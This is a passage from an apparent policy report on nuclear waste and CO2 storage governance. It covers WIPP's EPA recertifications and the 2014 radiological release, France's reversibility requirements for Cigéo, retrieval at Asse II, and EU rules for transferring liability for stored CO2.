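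| DOE | Nuclear safety at its own site | Direct its contractor or stop work |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | DOE's nuclear safety | Investigate and recommend, but not give orders |

The New Mexico Environment Department acknowledges that the state has no authority over the radioactivity of the waste. The Department of Energy (DOE) therefore largely supervises itself on nuclear safety while the plant operates. The *Independent Assessment of the 2025 Annual Full-Participation Emergency Management Exercise* (2026), for example, is one DOE office's report on how another DOE office and its contractor handled an emergency drill.

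### How a recertification works

EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* describes the procedure:

1. DOE submits an application that covers what has changed since the last one and includes an updated performance assessment.
2. EPA invites public comments and checks whether the application is complete. At this stage it can ask for more data or new calculations.
3. EPA declares the application complete, which starts a six-month period for the decision. Comments close 30 days after it publishes this notice.
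4. EPA decides whether WIPP still complies.

Between applications, DOE monitors ten quantities, including the creep of the salt, the groundwater above it, the radioactivity emplaced so far and the rate of oil and gas drilling nearby. It compares them every year with the values assumed in the performance assessment. EPA inspects the monitoring annually, and DOE must report significant changes without waiting for the next application.

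The drilling rate matters most, because in DOE's calculations nothing escapes from WIPP unless someone drills into it. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant's Compliance* (2017) lists four routes. A drill can bring up waste that it cuts through or that collapses into the hole. Gas pressure can push loose solid waste up the borehole. It can also push up brine containing dissolved plutonium and similar elements. Finally, contaminated brine can rise into the Culebra, a water-bearing rock layer, and flow sideways to the site boundary.

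Analysts add up the releases over 10,000 years as

*R = Σ Qᵢ / Lᵢ*

where *Qᵢ* is the amount of radionuclide *i* that escapes and *Lᵢ* is the limit for it. An R of 1 is the set quantity in EPA's containment standard, and the stricter of its two probability limits applies at an R of 10. The limits *Lᵢ* are proportional to the amount of waste. If DOE doubled the radioactivity in the repository, each limit would double too, and a release twice as large would give the same R. The test therefore measures how well the repository contains what is in it, and says less about how much could come out.

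### Five decisions in favour

EPA has approved every application so far:

| Application | EPA found it complete | Decision | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | May 1997 | May 1998 | 19 months |
| March 2004 | September 2005 | March 2006 | 24 months |
| March 2009 | June 2010 | November 2010 | 20 months |
| March 2014 | January 2017 | July 2017 | 40 months |
| March 2019 | November 2021 | May 2022 | 37 months |

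Most of the scrutiny happens before EPA declares an application complete, when no deadline applies. The review of the 2014 application took 40 months, 34 of them in that phase. EPA made DOE run four extra sets of calculations to see how much the results depended on disputed values. It focused on how much plutonium would dissolve in brine, how quickly steel would corrode and produce gas, and how likely drilling was to hit pressurised brine beneath the repository.

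DOE had revised all three for that application, along with the drilling rate and the strength of the waste. It had also replaced the concrete barriers planned for the panel entrances with 30 metres of crushed salt, a change EPA approved in October 2014. For the 2019 application, DOE assumed that it would leave four filled panels without such barriers, abandon another panel and dig an extra shaft. Its calculated releases rose slightly but stayed within the limits.

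An unbroken run of approvals could mean that the repository is sound or that EPA is unwilling to refuse. Either way, the reviews have had some effect, because DOE had to redo calculations and defend its inputs. EPA's *WIPP News* reports that the agency more recently rejected the use of data from experiments with plutonium and magnetite, an iron oxide, because the experiments did not match the accepted model of conditions in the repository. It also barred results from some experiments with iron metal because the scientists had not documented them to the required standard.

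These disputes take time, and in 2023 DOE asked EPA for a longer interval between applications. They had been due every five years. EPA agreed that the next one would be due five years after it had found the last one complete, so a slow completeness review now delays the next application. The next application is therefore due on 26 November 2026, seven years and eight months after the 2019 application.

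There is no public confirmation that DOE met that date. DOE was preparing the application, since *LANL ACRSP Parameter Recommendations for CRA-2026 Performance Assessment* proposes chemical values for the new calculation. EPA's recertification page, last updated on 29 September, still listed the application as forthcoming. DOE's *2026 Stakeholder Information Documents* (2026) has entries up to 3 December and does not mention the application, but it mainly lists documents for the state permit. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that DOE missed the date, because EPA received the 2014 application in March and did not give public notice of it until October.

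### Changes between reviews

DOE has to request changes to the repository separately, because recertification does not authorise them. A recent example is its request for two replacement panels.

WIPP's original design had the equivalent of ten panels. DOE lost about 1.8 panels' worth of space to unstable ground and contamination from the 2014 accident, and asked EPA to let it add panels 11 and 12. EPA held public meetings in New Mexico in August 2024, approved the request on 31 July 2025 and published the decision on 19 August. Energy Central's *EPA okays DOE expansion of New Mexico nuclear waste project* quotes EPA's finding that the new panels gave "a reasonable expectation" of staying within the 10,000-year limits.

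By then DOE had been mining panel 11 since December 2023, two months after New Mexico renewed its permit with both panels included. If EPA had refused, DOE could not have put waste in the space it had mined at considerable expense. The separate procedure lets EPA examine a change when DOE proposes it, which is better than waiting years for the next application. But EPA may then judge a series of changes one at a time, and it considers them together only at the next recertification.

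### February 2014

On 5 February 2014 a truck hauling salt caught fire underground. All 86 people in the mine got out, and six went to hospital with smoke inhalation. DOE's investigators blamed flammable fluid that had built up on the old vehicle and probably touched hot parts of its engine. The contractor had disabled the truck's automatic extinguisher.

Nine days later, late in the evening of 14 February, an alarm sounded on a monitor sampling the air leaving panel 7, where workers had recently begun to place waste. Nobody was underground. The ventilation system automatically reduced the airflow and sent the exhaust through high-efficiency filters, but two dampers meant to close the duct that bypassed the filters did not seal tightly. Some contaminated air leaked past them to the surface. An independent monitoring station about a kilometre away later found plutonium and americium on its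 own air filter.

More than 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material. DOE estimated their doses at less than 0.1 mSv each, and the highest dose to a member of the public at less than 0.01 mSv. The average American receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources. EPA also examined the monitoring data to confirm that the release had stayed below its limits for an operating site.

Underground cameras first showed a drum with a broken lid in May. The drum had come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in northern New Mexico, and held nitrate salts left over from processing plutonium. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire. Workers at Los Alamos should have soaked up liquid in the drum with an inorganic absorbent, such as the mineral zeolite, but the written procedure mistakenly said "organic", and they used a cat litter made from wheat. The mixture of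 nitrate and wheat heated itself until the drum burst.

In its final report, published in April 2015, DOE's investigation board put the root cause at Los Alamos, where the contractor had failed to follow its own hazardous waste permit and DOE's controls for packing waste. An earlier report by the board had criticised WIPP itself for poor maintenance, a weak safety culture and inadequate supervision by DOE's local office. The mistake with the litter was small, and several groups had the chance to catch it.

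DOE resumed placing waste at WIPP on 4 January 2017, almost three years after the release, and began accepting shipments from other sites in April. It first estimated that recovery would cost about $240 million, excluding a new ventilation system. The *Los Angeles Times* estimated in 2016 that the total could exceed $2 billion, including the years of delay. DOE also agreed to a settlement of about $74 million with New Mexico. While WIPP was shut, DOE sent some Los Alamos waste to a commercial site in Texas for temporary storage, and about 56 cubic metres were still there at the end of 2024.

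### Why the reviews did not cover this failure

EPA's containment standard applies only after disposal, so the performance assessment assumes a full, closed repository and estimates what a future drilling crew might bring up. A closed repository has no open rooms or fans, so the assessment does not cover a drum bursting in an open room and fans carrying its contents to the surface, and even a perfect assessment would have given no warning of the accident.

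EPA came closest to the problem through its checks on waste. Every site that ships waste to WIPP needs EPA's approval for how it identifies the contents of its containers. EPA found the approved systems, including the one at Los Alamos, technically adequate for 2007 to 2012, the years covered by the 2014 application. But the checks were mainly meant to establish the physical and radioactive contents needed for the long-term calculation. That calculation includes nitrate and organic material because microbes can use both to produce gas over centuries, but it uses totals for the whole repository, which don't show whether both are in the same drum.

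New Mexico's permit for WIPP and DOE's own acceptance criteria both prohibited waste that could ignite or react violently, but enforcing them depended on Los Alamos describing its drums correctly. The laboratory's records were wrong, so the drum passed every later check that only reviewed those records.

More frequent recertification would not have helped much. Los Alamos changed its packing procedure in 2012, and the drum burst within months of being packed. DOE submitted its next application on 26 March 2014, less than six weeks after the release. Even an annual review would have covered the 10,000-year calculation, which does not include the period in which the drum burst. An inspector who read the procedure at Los Alamos and asked a chemist about it could have found the error within hours.

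### What the accident says about the 10,000-year case

On one reading, the arrangement worked, because the monitor detected the release, the ventilation switched to filters, and the doses were a small fraction of natural background. The release did not change the salt, the brine or the likelihood of future drilling, on which the long-term case depends. EPA took this view when it recertified WIPP in July 2017, stating that its decision was primarily about long-term compliance and was not linked to the reopening.

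The doses were small partly by luck, because the drum burst at night, when the mine was empty. On a working day, people could have been in the path of the contaminated air before it reached any filter. The investigators also found failures, from leaking dampers to weak supervision, which indicate that the system was not working.

The accident also affected the long-term safety case. The contamination led DOE to abandon a planned panel, leave out the barriers at some filled panels and add a ventilation shaft, which changed the repository that EPA had certified. EPA acknowledged in 2017 that the design it was reviewing was "likely to change" and that DOE had not yet given it specific plans. It decided that it had enough information anyway, and asked for stronger technical justification and independent reviews in future applications. The decision was legally sound, but for several years the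 certificate covered a design that nobody intended to complete. The changes made little difference to the results when DOE included them in its 2019 calculation.

In *Nature* in January 2016, Cameron Tracy, Megan Dustin and Rodney Ewing, then at Stanford University, argued instead that the accident had exposed overconfidence in the safety assessment. They reasoned that DOE had failed to foresee a release within 15 years of opening, so it had little reason to be so sure about the next 10,000 years. The government was considering WIPP for 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, and the three researchers wanted DOE to reassess the repository first.

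This goes too far as a criticism of the calculation. The performance assessment made no prediction about operating accidents, so the release could not contradict it, and the burst drum provided no evidence about how fast plutonium dissolves in brine.

The criticism is much more persuasive when applied to the inputs. The assessment depends on what DOE and its contractors report about the contents of the drums and the construction of the panels. The accident showed that a significant error in a description could pass through several organisations unnoticed. Such errors will often cancel out or become negligible in a total, but an error repeated across a whole waste stream would not. Tracy and colleagues also had good reason to doubt that analysts had thought of everything. The worst-case arithmetic for self-driving vehicles shows how a modest doubt of this sort can outweigh a very small calculated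 risk.

The government decided in April 2024 to dilute the 34 tonnes with other material and send it to WIPP. In DOE's calculation for the latest expansion, average releases were below the limits. DOE did the calculation to support an environmental review and did not submit it to EPA as proof of compliance.

### A longer operating period

DOE now expects to keep WIPP open far longer than it planned when EPA first certified the site. Nuclear News' *DOE plans to expand WIPP's capacity and operational life* (2026) reports that DOE signed a decision on 18 August 2026 to extend operation to about 2083. DOE's 1997 environmental study had assumed 35 years of disposal, and the new plan adds 50. DOE also wants seven more panels, numbered 13 to 19, to reach the volume that Congress allows.

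Another 50 years of operation hardly affects the 10,000-year calculation, but it matters a great deal for operating safety. If the chance of an accident like the one in 2014 were one in 50 each year, the chance of at least one would be about 51 per cent over 35 years and 82 per cent over 85. One release since 1999 is far too little evidence to establish the true rate, but at any given rate, a longer operating period makes another release more likely.

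WIPP has essential assets in poor condition and has had near-accidents, and both are concerns that recertification is not designed to detect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the site's 56 essential assets in substandard or inadequate condition in 2023, as quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* of 11 March (2026). The safety board's staff reported that the site narrowly avoided two accidents in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

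New Mexico is pressing DOE harder than any other authority, mainly over waste that has not reached WIPP. In April 2026 the state published a draft permit that would require Los Alamos's old waste to make up 55 per cent of the volume disposed of from 2027 to 2031 and 75 per cent after that, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED issues draft Waste Isolation Pilot Plant permit* (2026). By August EPA was threatening to take over the state's hazardous waste programme, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* of 18 August (2026). The state called the threat unprecedented and impractical.

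On 4 December New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous waste permit. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the state also ordered DOE to remove the 2,600 drums stored at Los Alamos by the end of 2031, and warned of fines of $5,000 a day. Wildfires have come close to the drums before. WIPP will stay open while the state drafts a new permit, since closing it would leave nowhere to send the drums.

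## Keeping disposal reversible: France's Cigéo and the conflict with passive safety

If New Mexico revokes WIPP's permit, the drums already underground will stay there and the salt will keep closing around them. France wants to keep more options open at Cigéo, the repository it plans to build about 500 metres down in clay near Bure, in the east of the country. By law, Cigéo must be reversible, meaning that later generations can revise or undo earlier decisions. This includes retrievability, the technical ability to take emplaced waste out again. Both are easiest while the tunnels are open, but a repository becomes safe without human help only after it is filled and sealed.

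Andra, the national waste agency, would put 83,000 cubic metres of waste in Cigéo. About 10,000 cubic metres of it is high-level waste, mainly glass from reprocessing, and the rest is long-lived intermediate-level waste.

### What the law means by reversibility

A 2006 law barred the government from authorising a deep repository unless it would stay reversible for at least 100 years, as two members of parliament, Amblard and Salmon, recount in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (2026). A second law, in 2016, defined the term. Successive generations must be able either to go on building and operating the repository in sections, or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The definition has four components:

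| Component | What Andra has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive construction | Build in sections, learning from each | About 20 per cent of the final underground area comes first |
| Adaptable design | Allow for different waste | Spent fuel, if France stopped reprocessing it |
| Flexible operation | Cope with changes in deliveries and closure dates | Packages that arrive later than planned |
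| Retrievability | Be able to take packages out | Trials with the first waste |

Only retrievability allows waste to be taken back out after it is buried. The other three mostly preserve choices about waste that is still at the surface, and adaptability can also prepare Cigéo to take more waste. Andra has studied whether the site could hold the waste from six new reactors and from running the existing ones for 60 years. Andra would still need a new authorisation to raise the site's maximum capacity.

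The law also ties retrieval to the plans for operating and closing the repository. Andra can therefore close Cigéo section by section within the 100 years, and each closure makes the packages behind it harder to reach. Only Parliament can authorise final closure, which Andra expects in about 2150. If Parliament kept putting the decision off, Cigéo would stay open and continue to depend on its staff and ventilation.

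At least every five years, Andra must review how it is carrying out reversibility. The Senate shortened the interval from the ten years originally proposed, according to committee minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

The 2016 law also postponed Parliament's vote. Previously, Parliament had to pass a law before the government could authorise the repository. The vote now comes after a pilot phase, when legislators will know much more but Andra will already have spent heavily. A director at the fuel company Orano told Amblard and Salmon that initial construction would cost €9.7 billion, more than a quarter of the official total. (Amblard and Salmon put that total at €37 billion, and Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) puts it at €33.4 billion.) As with Finland's repository, money already spent makes finishing look cheaper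 than any alternative.

### The pilot industrial phase

The law requires operation to begin with a pilot phase that tests both reversibility and the safety case. Andra wants to count the phase from the day the government authorises the repository. It would then run in three parts:

1. Andra builds the shafts, ramps and first disposal cells, and tests the equipment without radioactive waste.
2. In about 2050, if ASNR gives a limited commissioning permission, Andra starts up the plant.
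3. For about five years, Andra places real packages underground and practises taking some out.

The first section would have four cells for intermediate-level waste, a small area for high-level waste and full-scale trial seals. Andra has chosen six types of intermediate-level package and three types of high-level package that give off little heat. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the regulator's formal opinion on the project, calls these packages suitable for testing how Andra would handle and emplace waste.

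Retrieval will be hardest in the high-level waste cells, which are narrow horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long. A robot has to grip a package and pull it back along the tube, while the clay squeezes the tube from outside and the metal corrodes. Andra told parliamentarians who visited the site that robots could clean rust off the packages first. Trials within a few years of emplacement can show whether the machinery works, but they will provide little evidence of whether it can pull a package out of a tube that has been corroding for 80 years.

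The pilot phase also leaves out some of the most difficult waste. Radioactive sludge set in bitumen, which can burn, accounts for 18 per cent of the packages intended for Cigéo, and Andra does not plan to bury any of it during the pilot. High-level waste, apart from the three cooler types, is due only from about 2080. Parliament would therefore vote in about 2060, before either kind had been placed in the repository.

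Andra's proposed objectives include learning to run the plant, confirming in place the data used in the design, and testing retrieval. ASNR found them satisfactory in general but still preliminary. Most do not define success, because they describe activities that Andra could complete whatever the results were. A usable criterion would specify a quantity, a limit, and what Andra must do if the result exceeds that limit. For example, it could set the greatest force a robot may need to free a package after five years. DOE had likewise postponed most of its limits at Yucca Mountain until after the construction decision.

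### How the pilot phase ends

The phase ends with a longer political procedure than any other repository described here has faced:

1. Andra reports on the results.
2. ASNR gives an opinion, as does CNE2, a commission of scientists that evaluates French research on nuclear waste. The local authorities are also consulted.
3. Parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment evaluates the results.
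4. The government presents a bill that adapts the conditions of reversibility and takes account of the office's recommendations.
5. Once the law is in force, ASNR can authorise full commissioning.

ASNR wants Andra and the authorities to prepare for full commissioning while the limited permission is still in force. Stopping and restarting a nuclear facility is delicate, and skilled staff may leave during a long pause. These are good safety reasons for preparing early, but doing so also makes it harder for Parliament to refuse full commissioning. When members vote, the plant would already be working, with trained staff and more packages waiting, and the bill before them would be about the terms of reversibility. The procedure does not oblige the government to ask them directly whether disposal should continue.

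### Where the application stands

Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023. In its opinion of 25 November 2025, ASNR said it had "reasonable assurance" that Andra would be able to confirm the safety case when it applied to commission the plant. Like STUK in 2015, ASNR was judging whether the evidence was good enough for the present stage. It found that after closure the repository would contain its waste well, and that none of the remaining gaps ruled out authorisation.

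Several of those gaps concern important parts of the design. Andra has not yet shown how well its seals will perform, and they must restrict water while letting gas through. The first cement mixture Andra proposed for the space around the high-level tubes made the metal corrode quickly, and work on other mixtures is at an early stage. Corrosion also produces hydrogen, and under very pessimistic assumptions Andra's model gives gas pressures close to those that would fracture the clay on a large scale. ASNR also wants better evidence on fire, explosions and the bitumen waste, and a study of what would happen if people abandoned the repository before closing it.

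After the authorisation, the next step in the law is commissioning in 2050. ASNR therefore proposes to set intermediate requirements, some of them hold points:

| Before this step | Planned date | Some of what ASNR expects from Andra |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | 2028 | Results of ground investigations at the shafts |
| Shafts and ramps | About 2035 | A digging method that limits damage to rock where seals will go |
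| Nuclear buildings | About 2040 | More evidence on fire, flooding and aircraft crashes |
| First disposal cells | 2040 to 2045 | A limit on gas pressure, and results from trial high-level cells |

Andra must also update its preliminary safety report within ten years of the authorisation.

When CNE2 (2025) presented its report to the parliamentary office that December, it stressed that judging safety was ASNR's job. Its recommendations, as Amblard and Salmon quote them, mainly concern method. Andra had examined uncertainties one parameter at a time. CNE2 asked it to vary many parameters together in random simulations, because several moderately bad values can combine to produce a serious result. CNE2 also wanted more work on hydrogen in the high-level waste cells.

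Amblard and Salmon wrote for the same office, which adopted their report on 18 June 2026. Amblard's contract with the reactor builder Framatome is suspended for the parliamentary term. They propose that the authorisation list five problems for Andra to resolve before commissioning: fire in bitumen waste, corrosion in the high-level cells, explosions, the risk of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and the optimisation of the layout. They also want the office to examine in about 2040 how Andra would put reversibility into practice. This review would be useful because parts of the design would still be on paper and Parliament would otherwise wait another 20 years.

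They also describe how the local information committee at Bure hired a German chemist, Matthias Niemeyer, to check independently how Andra had modelled people accidentally drilling into the closed repository. Niemeyer raised 179 questions, four of which still lacked a satisfactory answer after months of discussion with Andra. Niemeyer considered the remaining problems secondary to the overall safety case, but also found that the regulator, ASNR, appeared to have no model of its own for how radioactivity would move through plants and animals to people. Without its own model, a regulator can still check an applicant's reasoning but is less likely to notice what the applicant left out.

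The public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026, although local people had been told to expect it in the autumn. It therefore overlapped with the parliamentary assessment that should have informed it. The inquiry drew 3,166 contributions, and its commission gave a favourable opinion in August, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The commission's two reservations concerned parliamentary oversight and reversibility. It wanted Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and later reviews of reversibility.

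Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) calls the inquiry an indispensable step towards authorisation, but the government makes the decision. The government had not authorised Cigéo by mid-September 2026, and Amblard and Salmon thought authorisation might come in 2027.

### Disputes over criteria and alternatives

The local information committees that follow French nuclear sites have a concern similar to the inquiry commission's reservations. Their national association, Anccli (2025), points out that no other French nuclear facility has to return to Parliament after the government has authorised it. The national waste plan had proposed that the regulator list the findings needed from the pilot phase to inform that vote. Without agreed criteria, Parliament would have to decide in about 2060 whether the results were good enough, using a standard that Andra could still be adjusting.

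Andra's answer so far is the document of objectives that ASNR called preliminary. Andra has time to improve the objectives because it has moved commissioning from 2035 to 2050, and ASNR thinks the extra years should produce enough results to complete the safety case. But more time for experiments does not settle who sets the criteria the results must meet. ASNR could set those criteria through its hold points, before Andra has any results to defend.

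Global Chance, an association of energy experts critical of French nuclear policy, objects that the state never considered alternatives fairly. It has long favoured dry storage near the surface while research continues. Officials reply that nobody can promise to maintain a store for thousands of years. A committee set up under the national waste plan concluded in March 2026 that there was no "realistic" alternative, and advised against delaying disposal to look for one. Separating the longest-lived elements and converting them in reactors would leave most of the waste untouched, and would not work for waste already set in glass.

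This is a strong argument against permanent storage but a weaker one against storing the waste for a few more decades, which will happen anyway because Cigéo cannot open before 2050. Andra's *Bilan des concertations sur la phase industrielle pilote*, the agency's account of its public consultations, includes commitments on both alternatives and reversibility.

The association's president, Bernard Laponche, also told Amblard and Salmon that Andra had chosen a sloping ramp over a vertical lift for purely economic reasons. The ramp's entrance is in a neighbouring department, so both departments receive tax revenue. Andra replied that it had chosen the ramp for safety, because it had found it difficult to prove that a package could never fall down a shaft, whereas a wagon on a 12 per cent slope can drop onto its rails and stop. That reason is plausible, but the critics have some support on the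 layout as a whole. In its opinion, ASNR found that Andra had not compared several designs on safety grounds and so could not show that its choice was the best.

### Why open tunnels and passive safety conflict

An open repository lets people inspect the rock, repair equipment, change the design and take waste out. It also lets in air, which corrodes metal and feeds fires, and in wet rock it draws water towards the tunnels. While the repository is open, workers have to go underground, and someone has to pay them, train them and run the ventilation. Sealing a tunnel removes most of these hazards, but also most of those options. Reversibility is a reason to prolong the operating phase, but Amblard and Salmon report that the people they interviewed generally considered this phase, which could last up to 150 years, the most dangerous part of the project.

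Hydrogen complicates the change from open to sealed cells at Cigéo. Radiation breaks down material in some intermediate-level packages and releases the gas, so Andra will ventilate the cells. When Andra closes a cell and stops the fans, hydrogen starts to build up and could explode until the oxygen inside runs out. Reopening the cell to retrieve waste could let oxygen back in. ASNR wants Andra to complete its safety case on the explosion risk before digging begins, and says that safe retrieval also depends on it.

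The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published a scale in 2011 that divides the loss of retrievability into six stages:

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell | Running the emplacement process backwards |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed section | Digging out the backfilled tunnels as well |
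| 5 | In a closed repository | New access from the surface |
| 6 | In a closed repository, with decayed packages | Mining the waste along with the surrounding material |

Retrieval becomes harder and more expensive with each stage of the scale, while the need for active control falls. The scale gives no cost figures because these depend on the rock and the design. Retrieval stays physically possible for a very long time, unlike the recall of released AI weights once strangers have copied them. The transitions between stages are natural hold points for a regulator. Moving from stage 3 to stage 4 should require more evidence than moving from stage 2 to stage 3, because it is more expensive to reverse.

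Taking waste out has its own risks, such as dropped packages, fires and radiation doses to workers. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of CNE2, told the parliamentary office that these risks mean any retrieval would need a justification. Andra likewise holds that retrieval must bring some advantage over leaving the waste in place. Amblard and Salmon acknowledge that some people will find this requirement contrary to the spirit of the law. The requirement is sound radiation protection, but a future government could not order retrieval simply because voters had changed their minds, unless it first changed the requirement.

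### Asse II: a retrieval nobody planned

Germany is preparing to empty Asse II, a repository in a former salt and potash mine in Lower Saxony. Its operators never meant to reopen it. Between 1967 and 1978 they put about 126,000 drums and other containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there, some 47,000 cubic metres. In later years, they tipped many of the drums down a slope of loose salt and covered them with more salt. This was quick and kept radiation doses low, but it left the drums in heaps, many of them probably damaged.

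Brine began to flow into the mine in 1988, at about 12 cubic metres a day for much of the time since, and the old workings have been deforming. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection took over in 2009 and compared three options: filling the mine, moving the waste deeper and bringing the waste to the surface. In January 2010 it chose retrieval, because that was the only option for which it expected to be able to show long-term safety. Parliament wrote retrieval into law in 2013, with an exception if the work proved too dangerous.

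The present operator, the federal disposal company BGE, published its retrieval plan in 2020. The plan requires a new shaft, remotely controlled machines, and a plant and a store at the surface. BGE aimed to start retrieval in 2033, 45 years after the brine appeared, and estimated the cost up to that point at about €3.35 billion, or about €71,000 for each cubic metre originally buried. The volume of waste will grow because salt around broken drums has become contaminated and everything needs new packaging, and Germany's waste programme allows for about 200,000 cubic metres.

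Miners can still reach the level where Asse's waste lies, which suggests stage 3 or 4 on the Nuclear Energy Agency's scale, but the condition of the drums makes part of the retrieval more like stage 6. A repository's stage is therefore a poor guide to the cost of retrieval unless the packages are intact and someone knows what is in them.

Supporters of keeping repositories open can cite Asse because people noticed the brine and can still act on it. Asse also offers an argument for early sealing, since the miners left large chambers empty for decades and the surrounding rock moved and loosened, which helped let the brine in. Neither lesson fully applies to a purpose-built repository. Asse was an old mine with a weak flank, and its operators chose it largely because it was available.

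France has a closer warning in StocaMine, a store for toxic chemical waste in a former potash mine in Alsace. It opened in 1999 on terms that included reversibility, and stopped taking waste after a fire in 2002. By then, Amblard and Salmon write, reversibility was already hard to achieve because records of the waste were unreliable, containers were deteriorating and the galleries were gradually closing. They think Cigéo avoids these mistakes. The important practical difference is that Andra intends to use standard, robust packages and to test retrieval with real waste before Parliament decides on full operation.

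### What other countries require

National rules differ in how long retrieval must remain possible and in what happens after closure:

| Country | Before closure | After closure |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Yucca Mountain | Retrieval must be able to start up to 50 years after the first emplacement | No duty |
| United States, WIPP | No fixed period | Removal of most waste must stay possible for "a reasonable period" |
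| France | Reversible for at least 100 years | No duty |
| Switzerland | Retrievable without great effort | No duty |
| Germany | Retrievable throughout operation | Recovery must be possible for 500 years |
| Finland | No explicit duty since 2008 | No explicit duty |
| Sweden | No duty | No duty |

The United States tied the retrieval period for Yucca Mountain to performance confirmation so that DOE could act on its measurements. France mainly wants to leave later generations a choice, so its period is twice as long and Parliament has a role.

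Finland's safety rules of 1999 required canisters to stay retrievable, but the decree that replaced them in 2008 dropped the requirement. In Sweden, an operator that makes retrieval easier must show the regulator how this would affect safety. Both countries use a method that depends on early sealing, because the clay around a canister can swell properly only if something holds it in place. Their canisters would still be recoverable. SKB freed a full-size one from its clay at Äspö in 2006, and strong copper containers in hard rock would be much easier to recover than the drums at Asse.

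Germany's 500-year rule concerns recovery, an emergency operation in which miners would dig a new route to the containers. It requires the designer to use durable containers and the state to keep records of where they are. Because it does not require any tunnel to stay open, it conflicts much less with passive safety than keeping tunnels open for a century does.

Swiss law provides for a pilot repository, a small area separate from the main tunnels that holds a representative sample of the waste. Monitoring there continues after the operator has filled the main tunnels. After this observation period, the government orders closure if it is satisfied that people and the environment will stay protected. Andra plans something similar, with instrumented "witness" cells that represent the others, and ASNR has asked it to show that these cells will be representative before digging them. If the monitored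 sample differs from the rest, because it is cooler or better built, monitoring it may not reveal problems in the main repository.

### When is another decade worth its risk?

Suppose an operator has filled one section of a repository and must decide whether to seal it now or keep it open for another ten years. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p · S > C + a · A*

where *p* is the chance that monitoring reveals a serious fault in those ten years, *S* is the saving from finding it while the section is open, *C* is the cost of keeping it open, *a* is the chance of a serious accident in the decade and *A* is the cost of that accident.

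The following figures are invented. Let S be €10 billion, C €200 million, a 1 per cent and A €10 billion. Waiting then costs €200 million plus €100 million, so the chance of finding a fault must be above 3 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault at the start, and that each decade of monitoring would reveal such a fault half the time. As clean decades accumulate, a fault becomes less likely and waiting brings less:

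| Decade | Chance of finding a fault | Expected saving | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0% | €500 million | €300 million |
| Second | 2.6% | €263 million | €300 million |
| Third | 1.4% | €135 million | €300 million |

The operator should wait ten years and then seal, but this answer depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. If most faults develop slowly, so that monitoring would reveal only one in ten each decade, the first decade of waiting saves just €100 million and the operator should seal at once. Separately, if there is a 1 per cent chance per decade that war or bankruptcy leads people to abandon the open tunnels, at a cost of €20 billion, waiting costs €500 million a decade and even the first decade only breaks even.

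The formula leaves out the value of having a choice. If future citizens would pay €40 million to keep the option of using the waste or treating it in a better way, the second decade becomes worthwhile too. The formula also leaves out the workers' radiation doses, which count against keeping disposal reversible for longer.

Keeping Cigéo open for a century looks far too long on these figures, but much of it has to stay open for most of that time anyway, because the waste arrives slowly and the hottest of it must cool first. Keeping the access tunnels open costs little extra while Andra is using them. The main decision is how long to keep each filled section open, and Andra could seal most sections as their results come in while keeping a few representative cells open.

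## Handing over liability for stored CO2

Nobody can enter a CO2 store to inspect it, as workers could with an open section of Cigéo. The operator compresses carbon dioxide from a factory or gas field into a dense fluid and pumps it into porous rock, usually more than 800 metres down. The CO2 is lighter than the salt water in the pores, so it rises until it meets a layer of dense rock, the caprock, and spreads out beneath it as a plume. Other processes gradually help to hold it there. Some CO2 gets stuck in the pores, some dissolves in the water, and over thousands of years some turns into minerals.

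The risk of a leak should rise during injection and fall quickly afterwards as the pressure drops, according to *Geological storage post-injection risk and liability* (2026), which the consultancy DNV wrote for OGCI, a group of 12 oil companies. A spent-fuel repository has the opposite pattern, because its barriers face their hardest conditions long after monitoring ends. The riskiest years at a CO2 store probably come while the operator is still there, so the case for eventually letting the operator leave is stronger than at a repository.

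### What Article 18 transfers

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC* (2009) lets the operator of a closed store hand it over to the state, as Posiva will hand over its fuel in Finland. The operator must have sealed the site, removed the injection equipment and made a payment. The 20-year wait after closure must be over, unless the authority is already convinced of permanent containment. The operator also has to submit a report showing at least three things:

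1. The injected CO2 has behaved as the models said it would. The Directive calls this conformity.
2. There is no detectable leakage.
3. The site is moving towards long-term stability.

If the authority is satisfied, it sends a draft decision to the European Commission, which has four months to give an opinion. The authority can depart from the opinion but must explain why.

The state then takes over monitoring and repairs, and the duty to prevent and remedy environmental damage. It must also surrender emission allowances, the EU's tradable permits, for any CO2 that escapes. At €80 an allowance, a leak of 100,000 tonnes would cost €8 million in allowances alone. The transfer does not cover claims under other laws, such as a neighbour's lawsuit. When the Commission was revising its guidance, Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry's association, argued in *Input to GD 3* (2023) that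 this gap in effect leaves operators with an uncapped liability, which makes projects harder to finance.

The operator's payment must cover at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. According to OGCI, the Commission's updated guidance recommends basing the payment on the site's own leakage risks and on how much CO2 could escape by each route. Until the transfer, the operator must also maintain financial security so that money is available if it goes bankrupt.

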